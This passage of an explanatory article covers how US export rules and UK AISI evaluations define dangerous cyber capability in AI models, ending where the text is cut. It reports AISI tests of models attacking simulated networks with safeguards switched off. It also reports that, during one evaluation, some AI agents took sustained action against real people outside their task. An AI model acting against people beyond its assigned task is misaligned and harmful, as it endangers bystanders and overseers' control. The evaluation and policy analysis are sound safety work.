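# How governments and AI companies define dangerous cyber capability in AI models

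## What AI models can do in cybersecurity, and how export control works

An AI model's cyber capability is its ability to find flaws in software, write code that exploits them, or break into computer networks, whatever the user's purpose. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, have become much better at these tasks since late 2024. Software companies want this capability to find and fix their own mistakes. Criminals and intelligence services want it too, and governments have been trying to define in law the point at which it becomes dangerous.

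Governments and AI companies draw the line for dangerous cyber capability in different places. US export rules on hacking tools depend on what a tool is designed for. Other rules depend on the computing power used to train a model, its score in a classified test, the damage an attack does, or whether the owner of a computer gave permission. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent export-control letters that led to two models from the AI company Anthropic going offline. AI companies also set their own limits, in usage policies and in the messages users see when a model refuses a request. Comparing these definitions requires a little security vocabulary, some idea of what the models can do as of December 2026, and an outline of US export law.

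### One flaw, from discovery to repair

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that someone can use to break its security. For example, a library website might show each reader her loans on a page whose address ends in her card number. If the site checks that she has logged in but not that the card number is hers, she can change a digit and see a stranger's loans. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability, such as a script that runs through every card number and saves each list of loans. A proof of concept usually does just enough to show that the flaw is real, for instance by having one test account open another test account's page.

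If the company that wrote the library's software does not yet know about the flaw, security people call it a zero-day, because the company has had zero days to fix it. In a penetration test, the library hires a specialist to attack its systems. It gives her written permission, agrees with her which systems she may touch, and receives a report at the end.

The specialist and the thief can type exactly the same things when they look for the flaw. Each notices the number in the site's address, guesses that a check might be missing, changes a digit and sees what comes back. The specialist then reports the flaw to the library, while the thief runs the script. Their later work can also overlap, since a library that doubts the report may ask for a working exploit, and a thorough penetration test uses stolen passwords and moves from machine to machine as an intruder would. They differ in permission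 and purpose, which the code doesn't show. Fixing the flaw also reveals it, because once the company publishes a corrected version, anyone can compare it with the old one and see where the hole was.

A request to examine the library's site is hard for a model to judge, because the specialist and the thief may well use the same words.

### Two meanings of "dual-use"

Security researchers call something "dual-use" if it is useful to both defenders and attackers, while export lawyers use the term for items with both civilian and military uses. The standard examples in export law are sensors, lasers and avionics, which appear on the control lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export rules.

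The two senses of "dual-use" overlap but are not the same. The library script is dual-use in the security sense but has no evident military value, while an industrial laser may be dual-use in the export sense but no help to someone attacking a computer. Official writing nonetheless mixes the two. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a US Congressional Research Service briefing, covers Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order on testing advanced models. It describes such models as potential dual-use tools because agencies want to probe them for "offensive and defensive cyber applications", and it also compares them to technologies with civilian and military applications.

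The shift matters because export control sorts people by country and organisation. This suits the military question fairly well, since armies belong to states, but it suits the security question badly. Whether someone is a defender or an attacker depends on whether the target's owner has consented, and both may be in the same country.

### How well the models do

The fullest public measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government's science and technology department, which has tracked cyber capability since 2023. In its simpler tests, the model must exploit a weakness in a self-contained target to reach a hidden piece of text, called the "flag". There are 95 of these narrow tasks, in four tiers of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. No model could complete the expert tier before April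 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on that tier 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

A capture-the-flag challenge tests one skill, but a real intrusion involves dozens of steps, so AISI built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to work through from start to finish. The best known, The Last Ones, has 32 steps across four subnets (separate segments of a network) and around 20 machines, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The model starts without a password. It has to survey the network, break into machines, steal login details, use them to reach other machines, and finally copy data out of a protected database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the steps are grouped into nine milestones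 for scoring. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete the range. It allowed models up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per attempt.

In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the 32-step range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps. The next best, Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which finished in 3 of 10. Digital Watch and The Decoder, covering a separate AISI write-up of GPT-5.5, reported 2 of 10. With only ten attempts each, chance alone would produce a gap as wide as the one between the two versions of Mythos Preview, in the newer one's favour, almost one time in five if they were equally good. Results on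 a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial control systems, are better evidence of a real improvement. The April version never completed it, while the newer one did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI has also tried to measure how quickly models' cyber abilities are improving. It assigns each narrow task the time that a human expert would need, then estimates the length of task at which a given model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model of 2025, the estimate was 16 minutes. AISI fits an exponential curve to the results of the best model at each date. In November 2025 it estimated that the task length was doubling every 8 months, or growing a little under threefold a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then scored well above both curves, and AISI said it could not tell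 whether they marked a new trend or a one-off jump.

These estimates are uncertain. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert guesses for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and the two newest models solved nearly all of them, so the tasks could no longer measure the limits of those models' abilities. AISI also set a deliberately low cap of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, because without a cap the models succeeded too often for it to calculate a horizon. However, removing any single model from the pre-Mythos data keeps the doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and figures from the research non-profit METR for general software tasks imply 4.2 months. The exact doubling time is doubtful, but it seems fairly secure that it is months rather than years.

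Later results support this. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which AISI published on 1 December 2026, describes a much harder range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route in. Zero Energy imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. Its accounts are split across three administrative zones, and the model has to take control of the research zone by recovering the scrambled form of its chief administrator's password. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, as Help Net Security reported in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had spent five months building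 the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

Cyber capability also spreads through open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers learned in training, which a model needs to run) anyone can download. AISI found that the recent Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

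### What a simulated network leaves out

The Last Ones had no defenders watching the network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded from the April result only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once someone had given it access to the network.

Zero Energy closed part of that gap by running automated protection software on its machines, but it still had no human or AI team responding to alarms. Help Net Security lists further differences from a working company. AISI had switched off one of Windows' stronger protections, which did not run properly inside the simulation. The network was small and had no cloud services, real users or leftovers from old systems. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected internal services from the start, so they did not have to break in from outside. AISI had also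 disabled the models' safeguards, the technical measures a provider uses to block, limit or reroute requests, so the public version of GPT-6 Astra behaves differently from the one AISI tested.

AISI nonetheless called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That is right about effort, since a bigger budget, better tooling or a human guide could all improve the results. It is less clearly right about the setting, because the models started inside the network and faced no defenders, which made the task easier than attacking a well-run company. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, makes a similar point in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He cautions that the result does not prove that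 AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. He also thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could by themselves compromise some British company networks, because many of those are less secure than the simulation.

Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-6 Astra on finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates of 39% on hard challenges and 63% on easy ones, compared with 17% and 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved a challenge in the top grade, which Irregular calls Elite.

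More realistic tests carry their own risks. During an AISI cyber evaluation that gave AI agents internet access, some agents took sustained action against real people, well outside their task. AISI disclosed this in August 2026, paused its highest-risk cyber tests, and reported on 1 October, in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), that it could resume most evaluation work. AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off, which is a sensible precaution but makes the test even less like the conditions an attacker would work in.

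### How US export control works

Most US rules on exporting civilian and dual-use items are in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. Exporters follow roughly these steps.

1. The item. Goods, software and technology all count, where "technology" means the information needed to develop, produce or use something. The EAR reach nearly everything in the United States and most things that originate there. Software and information that someone has already published openly mostly fall outside.
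2. The classification. The exporter looks for the item on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). In 4D004, for example, the 4 stands for computers and the D for software. An item that no entry describes gets the label EAR99 and can usually travel without a license.
3. The destination. Each ECCN carries one or more reasons for control, such as national security, and a chart in the regulations shows which countries need a license for each reason.
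4. The end user and the end use. Separate provisions require a license for certain named organisations and for certain purposes, such as weapons programmes. They apply even to EAR99 items.
5. The license or the exception. Where the earlier steps lead to a license requirement, a license exception may lift it. If none does, the exporter applies to BIS and waits.

Suppose a firm in Texas sells a program that penetration testers use to deliver what the EAR call intrusion software, roughly software that evades a computer's defences and then takes or changes data. The program falls under 4D004. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls*, that entry requires a license for every country except Canada unless an exception applies. The exception ACE covers most sales, so the firm can ship to a bank in France without applying for a license. It cannot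 use ACE for a customer in Iran, or for a customer anywhere if it knows, or has reason to know, that the buyer will use the program on systems without their owners' authorization. BIS may never learn of the French sale, because the firm classifies its own product and decides whether the exception applies. The firm is liable if it gets this wrong.

If the Texas firm shows controlled source code or technology to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to that person's country of latest citizenship or permanent residency. An engineer on an ordinary work visa counts as a foreign person, but a permanent resident of the United States does not. Akin Gump mentions an example from BIS's guidance in which government officials from certain countries attend a company's cybersecurity training.

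BIS can also require a license without changing the list or publishing a rule. Several of the EAR's end-use and end-user provisions allow it to notify a single company that it needs a license for named items, in what lawyers call an "is informed" letter. The letter binds the company that receives it and can take effect the day it arrives, whatever the item's classification. Competitors can keep selling similar products until they receive letters of their own. BIS does not normally publish these letters, so the public usually learns of them from the recipient. In August 2022 the chipmaker Nvidia disclosed in a securities filing that the government had imposed a new license requirement on sales of two of its most advanced AI chips to China and Russia. BIS published rules on advanced chips that October.

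The two routes differ greatly in speed. The Wassenaar states agreed their controls on intrusion tools in 2013. BIS proposed a US version in 2015, received more than 300 public comments, many of them warning that the rule would hamper legitimate security work, and went back to renegotiate. The final controls took effect in March 2022. That process took nine years, while the cyber ability of AI models doubles in months, so it is understandable that officials would use a letter instead. But the comments improved the rule, and a letter becomes binding without any chance for public comment.

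### What to ask of a definition

The same four questions apply to every definition of dangerous cyber capability discussed below, beginning with what it measures. A rule may be based on a tool's purpose, the resources used to build a model, a test result, or what a person did with the tool or model. Zero Energy complicates any rule that relies on a test. The public version of GPT-6 Astra and the version with its safeguards off share the same weights but differ greatly in what a user can get out of them, so whoever drafts the rule has to choose which version to test.

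Under the ordinary export rules, the exporter first decides whether it needs a license, and BIS checks afterwards. With an "is informed" letter, BIS makes that decision itself. OpenAI grades its own models against levels it calls High and Critical.

It also helps to know whether the threshold is public. Anyone can read export control entry 4D004 and argue about whether a product meets it. A company cannot do that with a classified score, nor can its customers with an unpublished letter, even though the product may become unavailable in either case.

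A final question is whether hosted access counts as an export. Hosted access means using a model on its provider's servers, through an app or a programming interface, without receiving the weights. Export law developed around things that cross borders, but when a user in Paris sends a question to a server in Virginia, the user receives an answer while the model stays in Virginia. Excluding hosted access from the definition would miss most use of frontier models, while including it would cover every foreign customer and possibly, through the deemed-export rule, foreign staff at the provider's own offices.

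## Export rules on "intrusion software"

The Wassenaar states wrote their controls on intrusion tools with commercial spyware in mind. The US entries based on those controls describe offensive cyber software more directly than any other part of the Commerce Control List, so they are the natural place to look for a rule on AI models that write exploits. Whether the entries cover such a model depends on their exact wording, much of which came out of a dispute with security researchers.

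### From spyware to security research

The 2013 controls resulted from campaigners' complaints that repressive governments were using commercial products to eavesdrop on dissidents and reporters, according to the Export Compliance Training Institute's *Cyber Surveillance Export Control Reform in the United States*. Access Now, a digital-rights group, gave the vendors FinFisher and Hacking Team as examples of the intended targets. Both sold programs that hide on a phone or computer, take data from it and carry out an operator's commands, along with the software the operator uses to control them. The Wassenaar states applied the control to the operator's software but not to the hidden program itself.

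Wassenaar decisions bind a member state's exporters only once that state writes them into its own law. The European Union had similar controls for years before the United States did, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Cybersecurity Community Beware*. In May 2015, BIS published its first proposed rule, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. The rule would have required a license for every destination except Canada, with almost no exceptions. Applicants would have had to hand over source code on request. BIS would also have denied licenses by default for any product that had or supported zero-day exploits or rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence.

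The draft's preamble stated explicitly that the entries covered penetration-testing products. It also counted unpublished research on vulnerabilities and how to exploit them as controlled technology, which alarmed researchers most. For example, a researcher in Texas who found a flaw in a German company's router would probably have needed a license to email the company privately about how an attacker would use it.

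The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had asked the public whether the rule would harm legitimate vulnerability research. According to its *Information Security Controls* (2021), commenters wrote that the entries were too broad and described the intended products inaccurately, that licensing would burden ordinary defensive work, and that the control on technology could cripple research. Steptoe adds that some officials in the United States and abroad also thought the whole effort misguided or badly scoped.

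The United States dropped the draft, and the renegotiation that followed produced three changes in December 2017:

- The entries for hardware and software now refer to the "command and control" of intrusion software. The 2013 text had referred to its "operation" and to "communication with" it, which could describe a great many harmless products.
- The technology entry no longer covers information that people exchange to get a vulnerability fixed or to respond to a cyber incident.
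- The software entry no longer covers products that only deliver updates with the system owner's permission. A program that pushes patches to thousands of machines has to install code remotely, so on paper it can look a lot like a platform for delivering spyware.

BIS published the revised text in an interim rule in October 2021, together with a new license exception, and issued a final rule in May 2022. The interim rule drew 12 comments. BIS expected it to produce about 170 extra license applications a year, at a total paperwork cost of $2,520. One commenter called that a gross underestimate, but BIS noted in the Federal Register (2022) that nobody had offered a better figure. The estimate is uncertain because BIS had no data on shipments under the new entries and assumed that 0.03% of them would need a license, but it shows that BIS meant the rule to be narrow.

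### The definition, element by element

The Bureau of Industry and Security's list of defined terms sets out what "intrusion software" means. A program has to meet every one of these conditions:

- It must be software, which the EAR define as a collection of one or more programs fixed in a tangible medium.
- Its maker must have specially designed or modified it to get past a defence. It may avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus products, firewalls and intrusion-detection systems. Or it may defeat "protective countermeasures", which are techniques for making sure that code runs safely. The regulation's examples include sandboxing, which confines a program to a sealed-off area, and address space layout randomization, which shuffles a program's memory so that an attacker cannot predict where things are.
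- The defence must belong to a computer or a network-capable device, which includes phones and smart meters.
- The program must also do some damage, in a broad sense. Either it extracts data or changes data on the system, or it changes the normal path of another program so that the program runs instructions from outside.

The definition excludes debuggers, reverse-engineering tools, hypervisors (which run several virtual computers on one machine), copy-protection software, and software that owners install to track or recover their equipment.

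Getting past a defence is the condition that matters most in practice. The thief's script from the library example extracts data without permission, but it is not intrusion software under the text of the definition. It does not try to avoid detection, and it defeats no protective technique because the library's site did not check whose card number it was. If the thief rewrote the script to spread out its requests so that the library's intrusion-detection system would not detect them, it would probably count as intrusion software.

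The definition does not mention permission, so a hidden program counts as intrusion software even when a penetration tester installs it on a client's server with the client's written agreement.

### The tools around the exploit

Software that meets this definition does not, for that reason, need a license. The entries cover the things that make, send, run or explain intrusion software:

- 4A005 covers systems, equipment and components specially designed or modified to generate, command and control, or deliver it.
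- 4D004 covers software specially designed or modified for the same three purposes.
- 4D001.a covers software for developing or producing the items in 4A005 and 4D004.
- 4E001.a covers technology for developing, producing or using those items.
- 4E001.c covers technology for developing intrusion software itself.

According to the *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an exploit is not a controlled cybersecurity item, even when it is unpublished and ready to run. It is normally classified as EAR99. A researcher can therefore send a working exploit to a foreign software company without BIS's authorization, and BIS will not ask anyone to reveal a zero-day to get a license. However, a military offensive exploit may count as a defence article under the State Department's arms rules, which take precedence.

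There are fairly good reasons to control the platforms used to run spyware but not the exploits themselves. Researchers and the companies that have to fix the flaws constantly exchange exploits, often within hours, and a license requirement would slow the repairs. A commercial spyware platform, however, has a vendor, a price list and a customer whom the vendor can check.

Some hidden programs, once installed, can also deliver or control other intrusion software. The FAQs treat such a program as intrusion software, which places it outside 4D004. So a tool that hides on the target and spreads its own exploits may be less strictly controlled than a console that sends the same exploits from the attacker's computer.

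Many everyday security tools fall outside the entries. The FAQs give port scanners, packet sniffers and protocol analyzers as examples. The entries also do not cover vulnerability scanners that find flaws without exploiting them, or penetration-testing tools that their makers did not design to avoid detection.

The 2013 agreement also covered mass surveillance equipment, which is now in entry 5A001.j. The entry covers only systems that do all of the following: tap a national or large regional internet backbone, extract large amounts of traffic, search it by personal identifiers such as names or email addresses, and map who is in contact with whom. It does not cover firewalls, products that monitor one company's network, or systems that can handle only a campus or a neighbourhood. An AI model that sorted intercepted messages could be a useful part of a covered system, but it would not meet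 the entry by itself because it does not tap a network.

### "Specially designed or modified"

Both main entries depend on the words "specially designed or modified". The EAR define "specially designed" through a two-stage test that lawyers often call "catch and release".

The catch stage tests whether an item's development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the function that the entry describes. The regulation gives the example of a garage door opener. One entry controls devices specially designed to set off explosive charges by electrical signal. A garage door opener sends an electrical signal, and a bomber could wire one to a charge. But it is not specially designed for that purpose, because its short range and simple coding are nothing like what a detonator needs. A device with long range, advanced coding and signals matched to blasting caps would be specially designed for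 it.

Software caught at the catch stage can still be released at the release stage, and three of the releases matter for AI. The first covers software with the same function and performance as an uncontrolled product already in production. The second covers software that its maker developed for use with both controlled and uncontrolled items. The third covers software that its maker developed as a general-purpose product, with no particular type of item in mind. For the last two, the maker must have documents from the time of development, such as design papers, marketing plans or contracts, that prove the software qualifies.

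Under the paperwork requirement, two programs could behave identically while only one was subject to export controls, because only one company had kept a record of what it was trying to build.

The list of defined terms does not separately define "or modified", so it is unclear whether someone who modifies an existing product for a controlled purpose can rely on the releases, which by their wording apply to "specially designed".

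### Who can receive the tools without a license

The technology entries, 4E001.a and 4E001.c, do not apply to "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". Vulnerability disclosure means identifying, reporting or analyzing a flaw with the people responsible for fixing it, in order to get it fixed. Cyber incident response means exchanging necessary information about an incident with the people responsible for dealing with it. These people include bug bounty organisers, company security teams and national emergency response teams. They do not include colleagues who swap exploit techniques out of general interest, but those colleagues can often rely on the EAR's general exclusion of published material and research intended for publication. The EAR also excludes courses in a catalogue open to the public.

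Several commenters on the interim rule thought these definitions were too narrow because researchers also share information that isn't about a particular flaw. BIS replied that the control had never covered much of this sharing, such as describing attackers' tactics or naming products with known vulnerabilities, and left the definitions unchanged.

Without License Exception ACE, the license requirement for the tools themselves would cover as many countries as the one in the 2015 draft. ACE's limits depend on the EAR's country groups. Group D covers countries that raise national-security, weapons-proliferation or arms-embargo concerns, and Group E covers embargoed countries and those the United States regards as supporting terrorism. eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, the government's online text as it stood in August 2026, allows the following for the hacking-tool entries.

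| Recipient | Does ACE allow the export? |
|---|---|
| Anyone in Group E, such as a company in Iran | No |
| A government end user of any Group D country | No, apart from some help to police and national incident-response teams in countries that are also in Group A:6, such as Israel and Taiwan |
| A private recipient in Groups D:1 or D:5 (China is in both) | Only for vulnerability disclosure or incident response, or if the recipient is a bank or other financial firm, an insurer, a civil medical institution or a US subsidiary |
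| A private recipient, or a government, elsewhere | Yes |
| Anyone, if the exporter knows or has reason to know of a planned unauthorized use | No |

The final rule added examples of a "government end user", including government research institutes, and telecoms companies and airports in which a government holds 25% or more of the votes. The term also covers individuals acting on a government's behalf. One company warned that exporters would have to check every foreign bug hunter for government ties before talking to them. BIS agreed that this would sometimes be necessary and kept the requirement. Banks, insurers and civil medical institutions are excluded even when a state owns them. ACE would therefore allow a firm to send a controlled penetration-testing program to a Chinese state-owned bank, but not to a telecoms company in which the Chinese state holds 30% of the votes.

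The exclusion for technology covers more recipients than the exception for tools. If the Texas firm discovers intruders in a Chinese ministry's network, it can explain the intruders' method to the ministry's security staff, because the exclusion applies to every kind of recipient. But it needs a license to send them a 4D004 program to help test the repair.

ACE is less restrictive for foreign staff in the United States than for foreign customers. Its restriction on private recipients in Groups D:1 and D:5 does not apply to deemed exports, such as sharing controlled source code with a foreign employee in the United States. A Chinese engineer at a firm's U.S. office can therefore work on the code without a license, unless she is acting for a government or the firm has reason to expect misuse.

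### Why many penetration-testing tools fall under encryption rules

The 2015 draft would have placed every hacking tool in the new entries, even one that used encryption. Under the 2021 rule, a product that falls under both 4D004 and certain encryption entries is instead classified under the encryption entry, provided that the encryption is present and usable.

According to the FAQs, penetration-testing tools commonly encrypt their files and traffic, which puts them in 5D002, the entry for encryption software. Tools that crack passwords or imitate security protocols go there too. All of these tools use a different exception, ENC, which has its own conditions. The Texas firm's program therefore belongs in 4D004 only if it has no usable encryption of the kind the encryption entries describe. If the firm ships a copy with its encryption locked until the customer buys an activation code, the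 locked copy is in 4D004. Source code can be split, with the encryption parts in one category and the attack parts in another.

An exporter could have added encryption to a hacking tool to move it to 5D002 and avoid ACE's ban on knowingly supplying tools for unauthorized attacks. BIS closed this gap in the final rule by adding the same ban to ENC for penetration-testing and code-breaking tools.

Entry numbers are a poor guide to how dangerous a tool is. Two programs that launch identical attacks can have different entry numbers because one of them encrypts the messages it sends back to its operator.

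### Does a general-purpose model fit?

The FAQs do not mention AI models, so how the entries apply to models must mostly be inferred from their wording, and BIS or a court could read them differently. When Commerce asserted control over advanced models in June 2026, Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the step novel and said that, if the models themselves were the controlled item, it would be the first time Commerce had treated a model this way rather than its weights or source code. The letters to Anthropic were not based on the intrusion-software entries, perhaps because the entries did not fit or because a letter was quicker.

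One difficulty is whether a model is software. The EAR define a program as a sequence of instructions, and model weights are numbers. BIS has put weights in a technology entry, 4E091, which suggests that it does not consider them software. But weights need code to run, and the two together look much more like a program. A server running them might also be a "system" under 4A005, which can combine equipment and software. The objection that a model is not software therefore probably fails for a working model, though it might succeed for a bare file of weights.

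The phrase "generation of intrusion software" literally describes what a frontier model does when it writes an exploit to defeat a sandbox. Its drafters cannot have expected this in 2013, when they presumably meant kits for building customised spyware.

The phrase "specially designed" complicates the argument for control. Claude Mythos Preview seems to write exploits largely with the same abilities it uses to read, write and debug ordinary code. Those abilities are not obviously "peculiarly responsible" for exploits, any more than the garage door opener's signal is for explosions. Supporters of control have a decent reply. The regulation accepts that different products can share the relevant properties, and a model that attacks networks far better than its rivals must do so because of something in its development. The garage door opener escaped control because it was bad at detonating explosives,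 and that reason does not apply to Mythos Preview, which is good at breaking into networks.

Even if that reply succeeds, the releases probably exclude a general-purpose model from control. Its developer expects customers to use it with penetration-testing tools but also with spreadsheets, tax software and many other products, and can show this if it kept records from the time of development. A general-purpose model therefore most likely falls outside 4A005 and 4D004, however well it scores on a cyber test. Under this definition, Mythos Preview's results in AISI's tests would matter only as weak evidence of what its developer was trying to build.

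The entries now have one connection with AI, through hardware. Open Gov's *Classification Details*, an unofficial copy of the control list, shows a newer paragraph in 4A005 for equipment that also reaches the performance levels of 4A090, an entry for computers with advanced chips. The paragraph applies to the machine that runs a hacking system, not to any model on it.

### A model tuned for cyber work

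Suppose a company trains an existing model further, rewarding it each time it writes an exploit that runs unnoticed by antivirus software. The purpose of that training matches the definition of intrusion software almost word for word, and the company's own records would show this, making the releases hard to use. If the tuned model counts as software, it very likely falls under 4D004 as software "modified" for the generation of intrusion software, even if nobody specially designed it for that purpose from the start. This is an inference, but a fairly strong one.

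A model tuned only to find flaws and write patches is much less likely to fall under the rule, because it resembles the vulnerability scanner that the FAQs place outside it.

Commercial products will often fall between these two cases. Security teams want proof that a reported flaw is real, so a company may train a model to write working proofs of concept. Many of these have to defeat protections such as memory randomization and then make a program run instructions supplied from outside, which meets the definition of intrusion software. The model would then count as modified to generate intrusion software, even if every customer used it for defence. The drafters dealt with defensive use through ACE, which would allow sales of this model to most private customers outside Country Groups D:1, D:5 and E. The company would still have to classify the model and check who was buying it.

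Developers also wrap models in software that lets the models attack real machines. If that software is specially designed to launch exploits and control compromised computers, it belongs in 4D004, or in 5D002 if it encrypts its traffic, even when the model itself raises no classification issue.

Publishing a tuned model could take it out of the rule entirely. If the exemption for published material applies to weights as it does to code, a company that posted its exploit-writing model for anyone to download would need no license under these entries, while a company that sold the same model to one customer in Shanghai might. Security researchers had good reason in 2015 to want the freedom to publish. But open-weight models are now only months behind closed ones, and the entries would not stop a developer from releasing the same capability to everyone.

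### An exploit that a model writes

BIS's answers come closest to settling this case. An exploit is not controlled under 4D004, and the entries make no distinction based on who wrote it, so a machine-written exploit is probably treated the same as a human-written one. It would normally be EAR99, with the usual exceptions for embargoed countries, named organisations and military exploits.

The answer changes if the model writes more than an exploit. During a long attack on a network, an agent may write a small program to track the machines it has taken over and send them commands. That program looks like command-and-control software, and 4D004 has no minimum size. The FAQs consider a similar case, in which a human tester writes tools "on the fly" while working on a foreign client's machines. BIS says that merely running software there is not necessarily an export, but that sending a controlled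 tool to the client's network and downloading it there could be. The same distinction would presumably apply to an agent working for an American firm on a client's network in Singapore, and someone would have to work out from the agent's logs which of the two it had done.

### Advice on building one

Advice raises the hardest question of the four. Entry 4E001.c covers technology for developing intrusion software, and under the EAR technology can take any form, including speech. A model that explains step by step how to get a program past a particular antivirus product may be supplying technology covered by that entry.

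Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argues that a foreign adversary does not need a model's weights if it can get controlled information from the model through an ordinary web interface. It says frontier models can probably already produce some of this information, and gives missile guidance code and radar components as examples. Applying this general argument to 4E001.c is an inference, but it requires no new legal theory.

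Most answers about hacking would still fall outside the entry. The EAR do not cover published information, so a model can repeat blog posts and textbooks or list products with known flaws. That exclusion would not apply to a new method that the model works out itself, because nobody has published it. The 2015 draft would have limited 4E001.c to technology "required" for development, a term that the EAR confine to the part peculiarly responsible for the result. The 2021 text omits that word from the paragraph, so a provider has less room to argue that its model's help was too general to count.

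Whether the rules allow an answer also depends on who receives it. The exclusion for vulnerability disclosure covers a user who maintains the affected software and wants to repair it, and ACE covers a private user in France. Neither covers a curious private user in China or a Chinese official who wants the method for an attack. All four could type the same question. The provider might know their countries from their accounts, but it would rarely know their jobs or reasons. This assumes that an answer sent from an American server to a foreign user is an export, which is disputed. BIS's FAQs say that running penetration-testing software from a server in the United States is not an export.

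The entries also do not control a finished exploit that a model writes for the curious user in China, but, strangely, they may control the model's advice if she asks it to teach her how to write one. BIS's distinction made sense when the people exchanging exploits were mostly researchers and vendors, and the people teaching others to write them might be training a foreign intelligence service. A model will do either for the same subscription fee, and for a user who cannot program, the finished exploit is surely more dangerous than the lesson.

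## Defining AI models by computing power, 2023 to 2026

The intrusion-software entries depend on what a maker set out to build, so they probably don't cover general-purpose models. In October 2023 and again in January 2025, the Biden administration tried a definition based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and attached legal duties to any model above a set threshold. The main threshold both times was 10²⁶ operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros.

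Nvidia's H100, the standard AI training chip of 2023, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. At that rate, a company would have to run 30,000 of these chips for a little over three months to reach 10²⁶ operations.

### A definition about ability, a duty about size

President Biden signed the earlier of the two measures on 30 October 2023. The Federal Register printed it as *Executive Order 14110* (2023). It defined a "dual-use foundation model" by these features:

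- The model trains on a broad range of data, generally by self-supervision, which means learning to predict parts of the data without human labels.
- It has at least tens of billions of parameters, the learned numbers that include its weights.
- It is useful in a wide range of contexts.
- It performs very well, or someone could easily modify it to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

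The order gave three examples of such a risk. One was "enabling powerful offensive cyber operations through automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation" against a wide range of targets. The others were helping non-experts make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and escaping human control through deception.

The order's wording on cyber capability is still fairly useful. It required a model both to find flaws and to exploit them, so a program that only lists suspicious lines of code would not qualify. Claude Mythos Preview probably would, given its results on AISI's simulated network, although the order did not explain how powerful a cyber operation had to be. The order also covered models whose providers had added safeguards, so the test was what a model could do without them.

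A small model trained only to write exploits would have fallen outside the definition, however well it wrote them, because it had too few parameters and too narrow a use.

In practice the definition hardly mattered, because whether a developer had to report depended on how much computing power it used to train a model. The order used the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to require developers of these models to give the government information about them. The Commerce Department was to set the technical conditions that would trigger this duty. Until it did, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

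The biological threshold was a thousand times lower, so the drafters evidently accepted that a specialised model could be dangerous at a much smaller size. They set no lower threshold for models trained mainly on code.

Companies above the computing threshold had to report their training plans, the measures protecting their weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get harmful behaviour out of a model. Until the government published testing guidance, these included the results of any tests of how well the model found software vulnerabilities and developed exploits. This approach was sensible because the government could use the operation count to decide which companies to ask and the test results to judge what their models could do. A company could work out before training whether it would have to report, and if its model was above the threshold but harmless, it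 only had to do some paperwork. The reporting duty did not stop anyone from releasing a model.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. A rule with much heavier consequences had taken effect a week earlier. It used the same computing-power threshold, but it was based on export-control law, so it remained in force after the revocation.

### A license for model weights

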